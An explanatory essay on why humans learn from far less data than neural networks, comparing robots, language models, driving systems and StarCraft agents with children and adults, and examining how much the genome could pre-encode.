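# Why humans learn from far less data than machines, and whether robot forecasting needs this explained

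## What it means to learn from little data

In machine learning, sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. People are sample-efficient on a wide range of everyday skills. Artificial neural networks, which are behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, often need far more data to do comparable things. This is a bigger problem in robotics than in most fields, because a person usually has to spend time producing each example of a robot doing something useful. Tying shoelaces is a convenient example, because researchers have taught it to both robots and children and recorded how much training each received.

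In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) trained a two-armed robot at Google DeepMind to tie a shoelace in a bow. They used 5,133 demonstrations, in this case recordings of people steering the robot's arms through the task. With the shoe centred and the laces stretched outward, the robot succeeded in 70% of 20 trials. With the shoe at an angle and the laces left as they fell, it succeeded 40% of the time. It could not recover if the shoe tipped over or the laces tangled.

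*Combined action observation and motor imagery improves learning* (Scott, Wood and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 28 children aged 7 to 12 with confirmed or suspected developmental coordination disorder, a condition that makes skilled movement hard to learn. Eighteen of them could not tie their laces at the start. Over four weeks, each child got about 2 hours and 40 minutes of lace training at home. Nine of the eighteen alternated attempts with videos of another child tying laces, imagining the feel of the movement as they watched, and eight of them learned. The other nine alternated attempts with an unrelated tablet game, and four learned.

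These children learn movements poorly for their age. The robot's demonstrations would total about 43 hours, assuming thirty seconds each. The comparison is rough because the children had been using their hands for at least seven years, and because the study counted them as having learned once they could complete the task, while the robot was judged on its success rate with an 80-second limit.

Cases like this raise the questions of why people need less data and whether someone forecasting what robots will be able to do, and when, has to know the answer. Sailors used tide tables before anyone could explain the tides, and a forecaster might similarly get by with extending a measured trend. But if the trend depends on the cause of the difference between people and machines, a forecaster who doesn't know that cause could be badly wrong.

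### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit adds up the weighted signals reaching it and passes on a result. The adjustable numbers, mostly the weights, are the network's parameters, and the shoelace network has about 217 million of them. Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the desired one. An algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the recorded arm movements and trained the network to predict the noise, so their loss measured the error in that prediction. At run time the network starts from pure noise and removes it in 50 steps, leaving a movement that fits what the cameras show.

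A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The shoelace robot's policy takes in four camera images and the positions of the joints and grippers, and outputs one second of movement. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulation of it tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

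Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes how large language models learn to predict the next token from trillions of tokens of text. This is an example of pretraining, which means training a network on broad data before anyone chooses a particular task. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller amount of data for one task. Robot developers now use both steps too. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports pretraining on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement, followed by fine-tuning on four new tasks. The smaller of two fine-tuning settings used 36 hours of data in total across the four tasks.

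In-context learning skips the second round of training. The user puts examples into the network's input, and the parameters don't change. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, lists physical demonstrations among the possible examples. Generalist AI built a robot model, GEN-1.5, around this idea. The model attempts a new task immediately after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, according to *Rewolucja w robotyce?* (Wojciechowska, 2026).

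### Three things to fix before counting

How much data GEN-1.5 needs depends on the success rate required and whether pretraining counts. Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva* gives the company's own figures. One demonstration produced an average success rate of 59% on ten short, simple tasks. About 50 demonstrations of a task, or five minutes of data, raised that to 83% after ten small updates to the parameters. The company also claims more than half a million hours of physical interaction in pretraining.

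This is why a figure for sample efficiency is meaningless without a specified task, performance level and starting knowledge. Starting knowledge is the easiest of these to overlook. Even the shoelace robot started with image-processing parts that Zhao and colleagues took from a network already trained to classify photographs, and a seven-year-old starts with more knowledge than that.

The task and the performance level matter just as much, and the same researchers have good measurements of both. They had their robot hang a shirt on a hanger and retrained a smaller version of the network on random fractions of the data.

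| Demonstrations used by Zhao and colleagues | Success, shirt flat and centred | Success, shirt rotated or crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | 30% | 0% |
| 4,329 | 85% | 20% |
| 6,493 | 75% | 70% |
| 8,658 | 75% | 70% |

The number of demonstrations the robot needed to learn to hang a shirt depended on the target success rate and on whether the shirt started flat or crumpled. To reach 70%, the robot needed between 2,164 and 4,329 demonstrations for a flat shirt and between 4,329 and 6,493 for a crumpled one. (The dip from 85% to 75% is probably chance.) To reach 30%, 2,164 were enough for the flat shirt, but the crumpled shirt still needed more than 4,329.

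People's results likewise depend on the test. In *The Proactive Synergy Between Action Observation and Execution*, Bazzini, Nuara and colleagues (2022) taught six nautical knots to 54 adults with no particular training in knots. After watching an expert once, the adults succeeded only about 10% of the time, so one viewing is not always enough. Results can also change completely with the definition of success. In *Does quality of novice hand-tied square knots improve with repetition*, 30 trainees tied 600 surgical knots, all of which held under a light load. That result alone would suggest the trainees had mastered the knot. But when the load was increased until something gave way, only 23.3% of their knots proved secure, and two surgeons did little better, at 27.5%.

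There is also the matter of what to count. Bazzini and colleagues gave each group twelve trials per knot but mixed them differently:

- one viewing and eleven attempts raised the success rate by 10 percentage points
- ten viewings and two attempts raised it by 25 points
- six of each, in alternation, raised it by 42 points

A tally of "twelve trials" leaves out all of that. The quality of the data also matters. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the shorter half of their 2,164 shirt demonstrations, which tended to contain fewer mistakes, success on the flat shirt rose from 30% to 55%. When they kept only the shortest quarter, success fell to 40%, perhaps because the cleanest recordings contained too few examples of recovering from an error.

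Headline numbers for robots deserve the same suspicion. *FACT* (2026) describes a robot model whose developers fine-tuned it with as few as 10 robot recordings, but they also used 90 recordings of humans, and the model had already been pretrained. Even a single demonstration may contain a great deal of data. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that a demonstration on the same hardware specifies how the robot should move at every instant, whereas an instruction such as "put away the groceries" leaves most of that open.

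### Computing and energy are separate matters

Sample efficiency is different from computing efficiency, which is how little calculation a learner needs to reach the same performance. Training one of the models in *ALOHA Unleashed* took 64 specialised chips about 265 hours, or roughly 17,000 chip-hours, and drew 512 million training examples. For the shoelace task, all of these examples came from 5,133 recorded demonstrations, so each demonstration supplied about 100,000 of them. Training for longer would have used more computation but no more demonstrations.

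Developers can use more computation to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that DemoStart, a system that trains simulated robot hands by reinforcement learning, needs a hundredth as many simulated demonstrations as are usually needed to learn the same tasks from real-world examples. It starts from easy situations and moves on to harder ones as it improves. The hundredfold figure doesn't include the computation used for this simulated practice.

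Energy efficiency is a separate measure of how much energy learning takes, in joules. New chips might halve the electricity used to train the shoelace robot while leaving the number of demonstrations at 5,133. The brain's low energy use, which comparisons with data centres often emphasise, does not by itself explain why a child needs fewer examples.

### Why a prior saves data

Data alone never determine what a learner should conclude. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner guesses "3,4 -> 5" because the numbers run in order. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it reuses more of the original characters. Both guesses fit the evidence, so the preference for one over the other must come from an inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation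 over another. A prior is an inductive bias expressed as the probabilities a learner assigns to each hypothesis before seeing the task's data.

A standard result in learning theory shows how much data a prior can save. Take a finite set of hypotheses H, one of which is exactly right, and a learner that throws out every hypothesis that gets an example wrong and then picks any survivor. Call a hypothesis bad if it would be wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad hypothesis gets any single example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is the number in the set. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

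m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have a 95% chance of ending up with a hypothesis that errs on at most a tenth of new cases. With 2^100 hypotheses to choose from, it needs about 723 examples. If it can rule out all but 2^10 of them in advance, it needs about 99. Each time it halves the number of hypotheses, it needs about seven fewer examples. Learning is possible at all because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so 723 examples are enough even for 2^100, a number with 31 digits.

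The result assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the cases the learner will face later, and that their labels are free of errors. A robot constantly violates the first assumption, because each movement changes what its cameras pick up next. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so a particular learner may need fewer. It also ignores computation time, and finding which of 2^100 hypotheses fit the examples could take impractically long.

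The formula gives unrealistic answers when applied crudely to a real network. If each of the shoelace network's 217 million parameters takes up 32 bits, the number of possible settings is 2 to the power of about 6.9 billion, and the bound comes to some 48 billion examples. The robot learned from far fewer. The usual solution is to weight the hypotheses instead of counting them. If a learner picks the hypothesis with the highest prior probability among those that fit the data, and the true hypothesis has prior probability P, then ln(1/P) replaces ln|H|. Learning a true hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 1,024 then takes the same 99 examples as before, however many unlikely alternatives there are.

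The weighted version also shows how a prior can do harm. If P shrinks to 2^−100, the requirement is back at 723. If P is zero, no amount of data will help, because the learner has already ruled out the truth. Suppose the real rule in the example above is addition, which fits "1,2 -> 3" and makes "3,4 -> 7" valid. A learner that allowed only for the other two rules would have to reject both when it saw "3,4 -> 7", and would have no rule left.

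Something similar happens in real networks. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the fixed mathematical functions inside the transformer, the standard design for language models, with curves fitted to one task. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and a puzzle of nested arithmetic, the tailored designs learned two to three times faster than the standard one. Speed was measured in training steps, so the gain is in computation at least as much as in data. On other tasks, most of the benefit vanished, and many of the tailored designs did worse than the standard transformer.

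People can also build a prior into a system themselves. Fox News' *Robots learn 1,000 tasks in one day from a single demo* covers a study in the journal *Science Robotics* in which researchers taught a robot arm 1,000 tasks with one demonstration for each. They built in the assumption that a task divides into lining up with an object and then interacting with it, and the system reuses what it stored from earlier tasks. That assumption rules out many possible movements for placing and inserting things, but it would probably help less with kneading dough.

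Griffiths and colleagues hold that a network's need for large amounts of data ultimately reflects its inductive biases. As an explanation of why people need less data, this is true almost by definition, and it leaves open the harder question of where the biases come from. A designer can build them in, but pretraining can also supply them. The same researchers note that a pretrained network may have quite different biases from an identical one trained from scratch. In a person, the possible sources include evolution and all experience before the task. The bound depends only on how much probability the truth has at the start, regardless of where that probability came from.

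## How much less data people need

Language is the easiest place to start because people and language models roughly share a unit of data, the word. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a person in talkative surroundings hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and a little over 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week would add about 10 million words a year, so Frank's upper limit for a well-read 20-year-old is roughly 400 million. Where adults talk much less, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by age 5.

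Other estimates fall inside those limits. Warstadt and colleagues write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words. Researchers often assume that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million over thirteen years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that people hear or read 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years of 16-hour days is about 105,000 hours, which gives his figure of roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood.

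Published ratios have lagged behind the models. Warstadt and colleagues put the difference at three or four orders of magnitude, meaning 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for the machine. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives the same range next to two numbers that don't fit it: 100 million words by age 13, and about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. Dividing one by the other gives 150,000. Patel goes higher, to "close to a million fold", on the grounds that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. His ratio needs 200 trillion. At 10 trillion it is 50,000. (A token is about three-quarters of an English word, but that hardly matters at this scale.)

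These ratios compare how much data each learner got, not how much each needed. Llama 3 also learned computer code and a good deal of law and medicine, and nobody knows how few tokens would have been enough for it to converse like a 13-year-old. Frank adds that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help, but give models hard ones.

He also points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, while a model trained on that much text can't learn from examples in its input. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the internal circuits behind this ability, called in-context learning, form only after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 25 to 50 times the 100 million words of a 13-year-old, and 400 to 800 times the 6 million of Frank's least talked-to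 five-year-old. These gaps are large, but far smaller than a factor of a million.

### Driving

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles, and Tesla customers have driven 10 billion miles using the company's supervised self-driving software. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 333 million for Tesla, or about 330,000 and 17 million times as long as the teenager's practice.

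But by the time people start learning to drive at 16, they have already spent about 93,000 waking hours watching things move and trying not to bump into them. If all of that counts as training, the ratio drops to about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel claims that at least three to four orders of magnitude remain even after this correction, but on these figures that holds only for Tesla.

Mileage is also a poor measure of training data. An hour on an empty motorway teaches a network very little, and a company may not train on every mile its cars drive. But the 200 million miles also leave out the billions of simulated miles Waymo trains on. The standard differs too, since Waymo's cars have to be good enough for a taxi service, and few people would trust a learner with 20 hours' practice to drive a taxi. The LessWrong post adds that the network has to fit on the car's own computer. Tesla's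 current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, so the network must be far smaller than a brain, and smaller networks generally need more data.

Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life counts, but he argues that no existing learning algorithm could drive like a person even if it had the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he says, somebody would have done this already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing. The post's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a hugely enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is still almost 900 times what the teenager needs. I wouldn't put much weight on the 60%, since nobody has built such a system.

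### StarCraft

AlphaStar, a system from DeepMind, reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first learned to imitate 971,000 games between people. At about ten minutes each, those amount to 18.5 years of play. Copies of it then played against each other for 44 days. The LessWrong post works out how much play that was, because DeepMind's paper doesn't report it directly:

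- 12 training set-ups each produced about 25,000 new game steps a second
- each step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time
- 12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds, or about 13,300 years

The post says that a person can become competitive in well under a year. Four hours a day for a year is 1,460 hours. AlphaStar's 13,300 years are about 117 million hours, or about 80,000 times as many. But "competitive" is well short of Grandmaster, and if a person needs 10,000 hours to reach Grandmaster, the ratio falls to about 12,000.

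Self-play required only computation, so DeepMind had little reason to limit it. The human games were scarce, and they total about 110 times the 1,460 hours. Byrnes would still count the self-play. Discussing AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that played 40 million games against itself, he argues that the number would matter even if nearly all of those games had happened "in its head". A person who plays chess in their head could be spending that time taking in something new. AlphaStar is also an old system, and newer ones have learned many simpler Atari games from about two hours of play.

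### Counting what the senses take in

The word counts leave out what a child sees. In slides from 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated this visual data by assuming that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second over the 16,000 hours a child is awake in its first four years. The total is about 1,150 terabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for a training set of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data as a language model.

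The LessWrong post corrects several of these inputs. Recordings from guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so the post counts the second eye as adding only a fifth more data. Some openly available models now train on as many as 40 trillion tokens. With these changes, a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes through the eyes, about 4 times the 80 terabytes of text in those 40 trillion tokens.

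The factor becomes 15 if a token counts as 4 bits, roughly the information it carries, instead of the 16 bits it takes to store. This comparison is slightly biased against the text because it removes the predictable part of the writing but keeps much of the repetition in what a child sees, such as a living room that looks much the same from one minute to the next.

Patel gets the opposite result by counting in tokens. He puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, well below the tens of trillions in a training set. Over 105,000 waking hours, 100 billion tokens is about 260 tokens a second. The corrected estimate for the eyes is 12 million bits a second, or 750,000 tokens a second at 16 bits per token. The two methods therefore differ almost 3,000-fold in how much of each second's view they count. A commenter on the post used a published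 figure of a billion bits a second for all the senses, about 80 times the estimate for the eyes.

No unit will settle this, because how much of the data is useful depends on the task. Someone learning to tie a shoelace has to see where the lace goes but can ignore the carpet. Byrnes also points out that anyone who counts people's visual input has to count the images that models train on, which these comparisons leave out.

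Blind and deafblind people are a more direct test of whether the volume of data matters. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory, though he says he didn't double-check. If he is right, a child blind from birth gets about 3 terabytes by age 12, far less than the 80 terabytes of text. Yet he says deafblind people and people born blind are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, though he gives no measurement.

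The argument is weaker if vision supplies a smaller share of the data. The LessWrong post guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together add as much data as vision. A blind child would then keep about half of the data, still more than the text contains. But losing half of the input, or even 99% of it, seems to do little harm to general ability, so it is hard to attribute the child's advantage to the quantity of sensation. Deafblind people still have touch and movement, which may be essential, and other people who communicate with them.

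### Giving a network a child's share of words

A cleaner comparison is to train a network on about as many words as a child hears and test what it can do. BabyLM, a research competition now in its fourth year, is based on this idea. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. The Strict corpus in 2025 included 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles. Entrants could also build their own corpus.

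A network can train on the same words many times, so the organisers now limit repetition as well. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists this year's limits on total training words, including repeats, as 1 billion for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small. That still allows ten passes through the full corpus, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one correct and one not. A network passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), a review of this research, reports best scores of 81% for networks trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. Charpentier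 and colleagues found that some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The best networks trained on about as many words as a child hears therefore come close to human scores on core grammar.

The 81% probably overstates how well the method learns from limited data. A 2024 system called GPT-BERT got that score before the limit on repetition was introduced, and a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-BERT scored 71.66% in the 2026 Strict-Small track. The versions and training texts differ, so the new limit may explain only part of the drop.

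Networks do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, whatever type or amount of text they tested. Children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

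Knowledge of the world is another weak spot, and more text of the same kind hardly helps. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) gives scores for one design of network trained on 10 million and then on 37 million words:

| Test | 10 million words | 37 million words | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 69.6% | 74.3% | 50% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50.4% | 50.8% | 50% |
| Keeping track of what is in which box | 17.8% | 17.0% | 20% |

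The best world-knowledge score in the 2026 Strict track was 59.54% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) came out, so a better design helps somewhat. Adding pictures has helped less than one might expect. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baseline models, and the only such entry in 2025 didn't either. The organisers suspect that the preprocessed images they supplied were part of the problem.

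Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Bazin and colleagues note that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children score the same on the grammar benchmark BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, warn against treating the present limits of language models as limits in principle. They point to networks that learned the wrong rule for forming questions, and to later ones that learned the right rule from the same dataset with a different training objective. The dataset therefore contained enough information to learn the right rule, though it wasn't a record of what children hear.

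### Seeing through a child's camera

Other researchers have given networks a child's view as well as the words. SAYCam is a set of recordings from cameras worn by three young children for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that one of them, known as S, was recorded for 194 hours between the ages of 6 and 30 months. If S was awake for 12 hours a day, a network trained on those recordings gets only about 2% of what S saw.

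In 2024, Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that a network trained on one child's recordings could learn to match words with objects. Such networks learn to give similar internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to mismatched pairs. In one common test, the network is given a word and must pick the matching picture out of four. A follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data and covered all three children in the dataset.

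The recordings are hard to learn from. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) explains that adults speak only now and then, and that the object they name is often out of view or lost in clutter. Its network looks for objects first, which raised accuracy at choosing among 15 options by 2.6 percentage points over the earlier design. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) could use only 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours as matched pairs of video and speech.

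Earlier networks also went through the shuffled recordings hundreds of times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one in a single pass, in the order the events happened, with a store of earlier examples to practise on. It came much closer to the shuffled version than previous one-pass methods did, but still did worse. So a small part of one child's experience is enough to learn the names of some everyday things. The standard test covers only 26 categories, mostly objects that S was looking at, with pictures from S's recordings. It leaves out verbs and grammar, and can't show whether the network would recognise a cup in someone else's kitchen.

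### The same lesson for children and networks

*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compares how 24 children aged 5 to 7 and an image-recognition network learned invented categories such as "modi". Both received six pairs of pictures, with one, three or all six pairs labelled. With one labelled pair and examples chosen to make comparison easy, the children scored 100% and the network 53% when shape defined the category. When size defined it, the children scored 69% and the network 91%. With harder examples and all six pairs labelled, the children scored 48% on size and the network 100%.

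The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because the network went over its pictures 200 times and, unlike the children, was told whether each unlabelled pair belonged together. Still, a single ratio seems unlikely to summarise the result, since whether the children or the network did better depended on which feature mattered. The ratios below have the same limitation, and the hours for driving and StarCraft also depend on the speeds and practice times assumed above.

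| Domain | Human data | Machine data | Machine ÷ human | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language to age 13 | 100 million words | 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 150,000 | The model learns much besides a child's language |
| Language to adulthood | 200 million tokens | 10 to 100 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 500,000 | The machine figure is a loose estimate |
| Learning from examples in the input | 6 to 100 million words | 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | 25 to 800 | Marks only when the ability starts to form |
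| Core English grammar | 50 million words | 100 million words, repeated | 2, before repeats | Networks still score lower and fail at questions |
| Driving, lessons only | 20 hours | 6.7 million hours (Waymo), 333 million (Tesla) | 330,000 and 17 million | Ignores the learner's first 16 years |
| Driving, whole life | 93,000 hours | As above | 70 and 3,600 | Miles driven are not miles trained on |
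| StarCraft II | 1,460 hours | 117 million hours | 80,000 | Self-play was cheap, and the human is no Grandmaster |
| Sight to age 12, against text | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | About 0.3 | Much of what the eyes send is repetition |

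## What evolution can put into the genome

The human figures in that table exclude everything from before birth. People who think the comparison is unfair to neural networks often say that evolution did the pretraining, so a newborn starts with hundreds of millions of years of data. Patel rejects this objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI* because the genome is too small to store a trained network. That claim about storage can be tested by counting bits.

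### How much the genome can hold

DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each base pair carries at most 2 bits. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives the length as 3,054,815,472 base pairs, counting the 22 numbered chromosomes and the X. The genome therefore holds at most 6.1 billion bits, or 0.76 gigabytes. The shoelace robot's network would take up 0.87 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter.

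Published essays put the size of the human genome at anywhere from 4 megabytes to 3 gigabytes, mostly because they count differently. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses one byte (8 bits) per base pair, as a text file would. *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives 400 megabytes, or roughly one bit per base pair, which is half the two bits needed to distinguish four letters. It also gives 4 megabytes for what remains of a person's genome after removing everything people have in common. That figure suits a comparison of two people, but it is too small here because it leaves out the shared instructions for building a brain.

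The number of base pairs given for the human genome varies slightly between sources. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) uses 3.2 billion, and *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* reports that the older reference genome lacked about 8% of the sequence.

The true information content is probably well below 0.76 gigabytes. *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome* reports that 53.9% of the complete sequence is repetitive, and if the repeats carried no information, only 0.35 gigabytes would be left. But a child inherits more than DNA. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* points out that genes can be said to "encode" something only if the surroundings supply the right resources, which for an embryo means a working egg cell and a womb.

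These corrections are small compared with the information needed to list the brain's connections. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) assumes 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. Identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 460 terabytes, without including the strength of each connection. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador says at least a million times, but his own inputs give about half a million. He calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

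Very small brains don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that a full table of which neurons connect to which takes at most 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

Patel is right that evolution can't have stored a trained human brain connection by connection, and Erdil reaches the same conclusion. But that doesn't rule out a small genome holding the results of an enormous amount of ancestral experience, provided those results compress well. For example, the rule for adding two numbers fits on one line, even though a network may need thousands of sums to find it.

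### What a small code can specify

The simplest example is a wiring rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which produces a uniform grid of any size.

The genome can specify more connections by using rules about types of cell. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a design in which each neuron expresses some of a few "genes", and a table gives the strength of the interaction between each pair of genes. With 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, the table has 100 entries but determines the strengths of as many as a million connections. The design also needs up to 20,000 numbers to record which genes each neuron uses for sending and receiving, and fewer if neurons of the same type share a profile. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, consists of many copies of one basic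 circuit. If so, the genome would save more space by describing that circuit only once.

The genome can also specify how a connection changes with use, when each part of the brain develops, which sights trigger a reflex, and which outcomes feel good or bad. A learning rule might need very little space. The LessWrong post discussed earlier suggests that the code for training a system with human-level general intelligence might fit in a few hundred lines. At 50 bytes a line, 300 lines would be 15 kilobytes, about one fifty-thousandth of the genome.

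### Passing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small code can hold a working skill. They used a large network to do a task, such as reading handwritten digits, and a much smaller one to stand in for the genome. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

In the digit experiment, the large network began each round of training by practising on 10,000 images. The small network then learned to approximate the resulting weights, and the large network started the next round from that approximation. After 500 rounds, the researchers used the small network to generate all the weights of a large network, which they tested with no further practice.

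| Task | Compression | Score before any practice | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500-fold | Close to fully trained | Twice the untrained score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9-fold | Close to fully trained | Runs, often by odd methods |

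Guessing scores 10% on both the digits and the photographs. The digit network saw 5 million images over the 500 rounds, counting repeats, and 1,973 parameters preserved most of what it had learned. This is direct evidence against inferring from the genome's small size that little of our learning can have happened in advance.

The inherited skill didn't make the network learn faster, however. On the photographs, a network generated by the small genome started at a higher score, then improved along the same curve as one that had started from random weights. The genome therefore reduced only the data needed to reach 76%. In The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, Zador hopes that using the genomic bottleneck as an algorithm will let networks learn from far less data. His experiment with Shuvaev supports that for a skill the ancestors practised, but not for one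 like tying shoelaces, which a child's ancestors were never selected for.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome trained on digits made a network slightly slower than a fresh one at learning to recognise clothes. A genome trained on photographs cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes through the images to one. Copying all the weights worked equally well, so the saving came from related experience and the compression only preserved it. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which picks out simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% in 3.2 passes and the direct copy took 4.8. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

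A small genome seems to have no room for some of the quirks that work in only one setting, which may be why compression can help. Without compression, the simulated runner often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The compressed version ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed runner did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, while the uncompressed runner had to unlearn its tricks and took much longer.

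These experiments still differ greatly from biology. The best compression ratio is about 170 times smaller than the brain's ratio of 600,000, although Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks could in principle compress further. Their method also writes what the large network learns back into the genome, whereas natural selection works only through which individuals survive and reproduce. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genome stores probabilities for each connection's strength instead of a fixed value, which makes the genome a prior in the strict sense.

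Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) extended the method to memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They built networks out of copies of one module. Each network read a stream of zeros and ones and had to determine whether the most recent digits contained an odd or even number of ones. To handle runs of up to 40 digits with modules of 80 neurons, a network needs about 243,000 weights between modules. A small network trained to generate those weights needed far fewer parameters, and the number hardly grew as the runs got longer. When the modules were small, the generated networks were also less affected by random changes to their weights. But Hamidi and colleagues measured efficiency per parameter, so their result doesn't show that the networks needed less data.

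### What animals and babies can do at birth

A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, so neither has had time to learn the skill from scratch. Zador argues that natural selection favours innate skills wherever they are possible. A species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will lose fewer young and breed sooner than a rival that starts at 50% and needs a month to reach that level. Learning helps when the world changes too quickly for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

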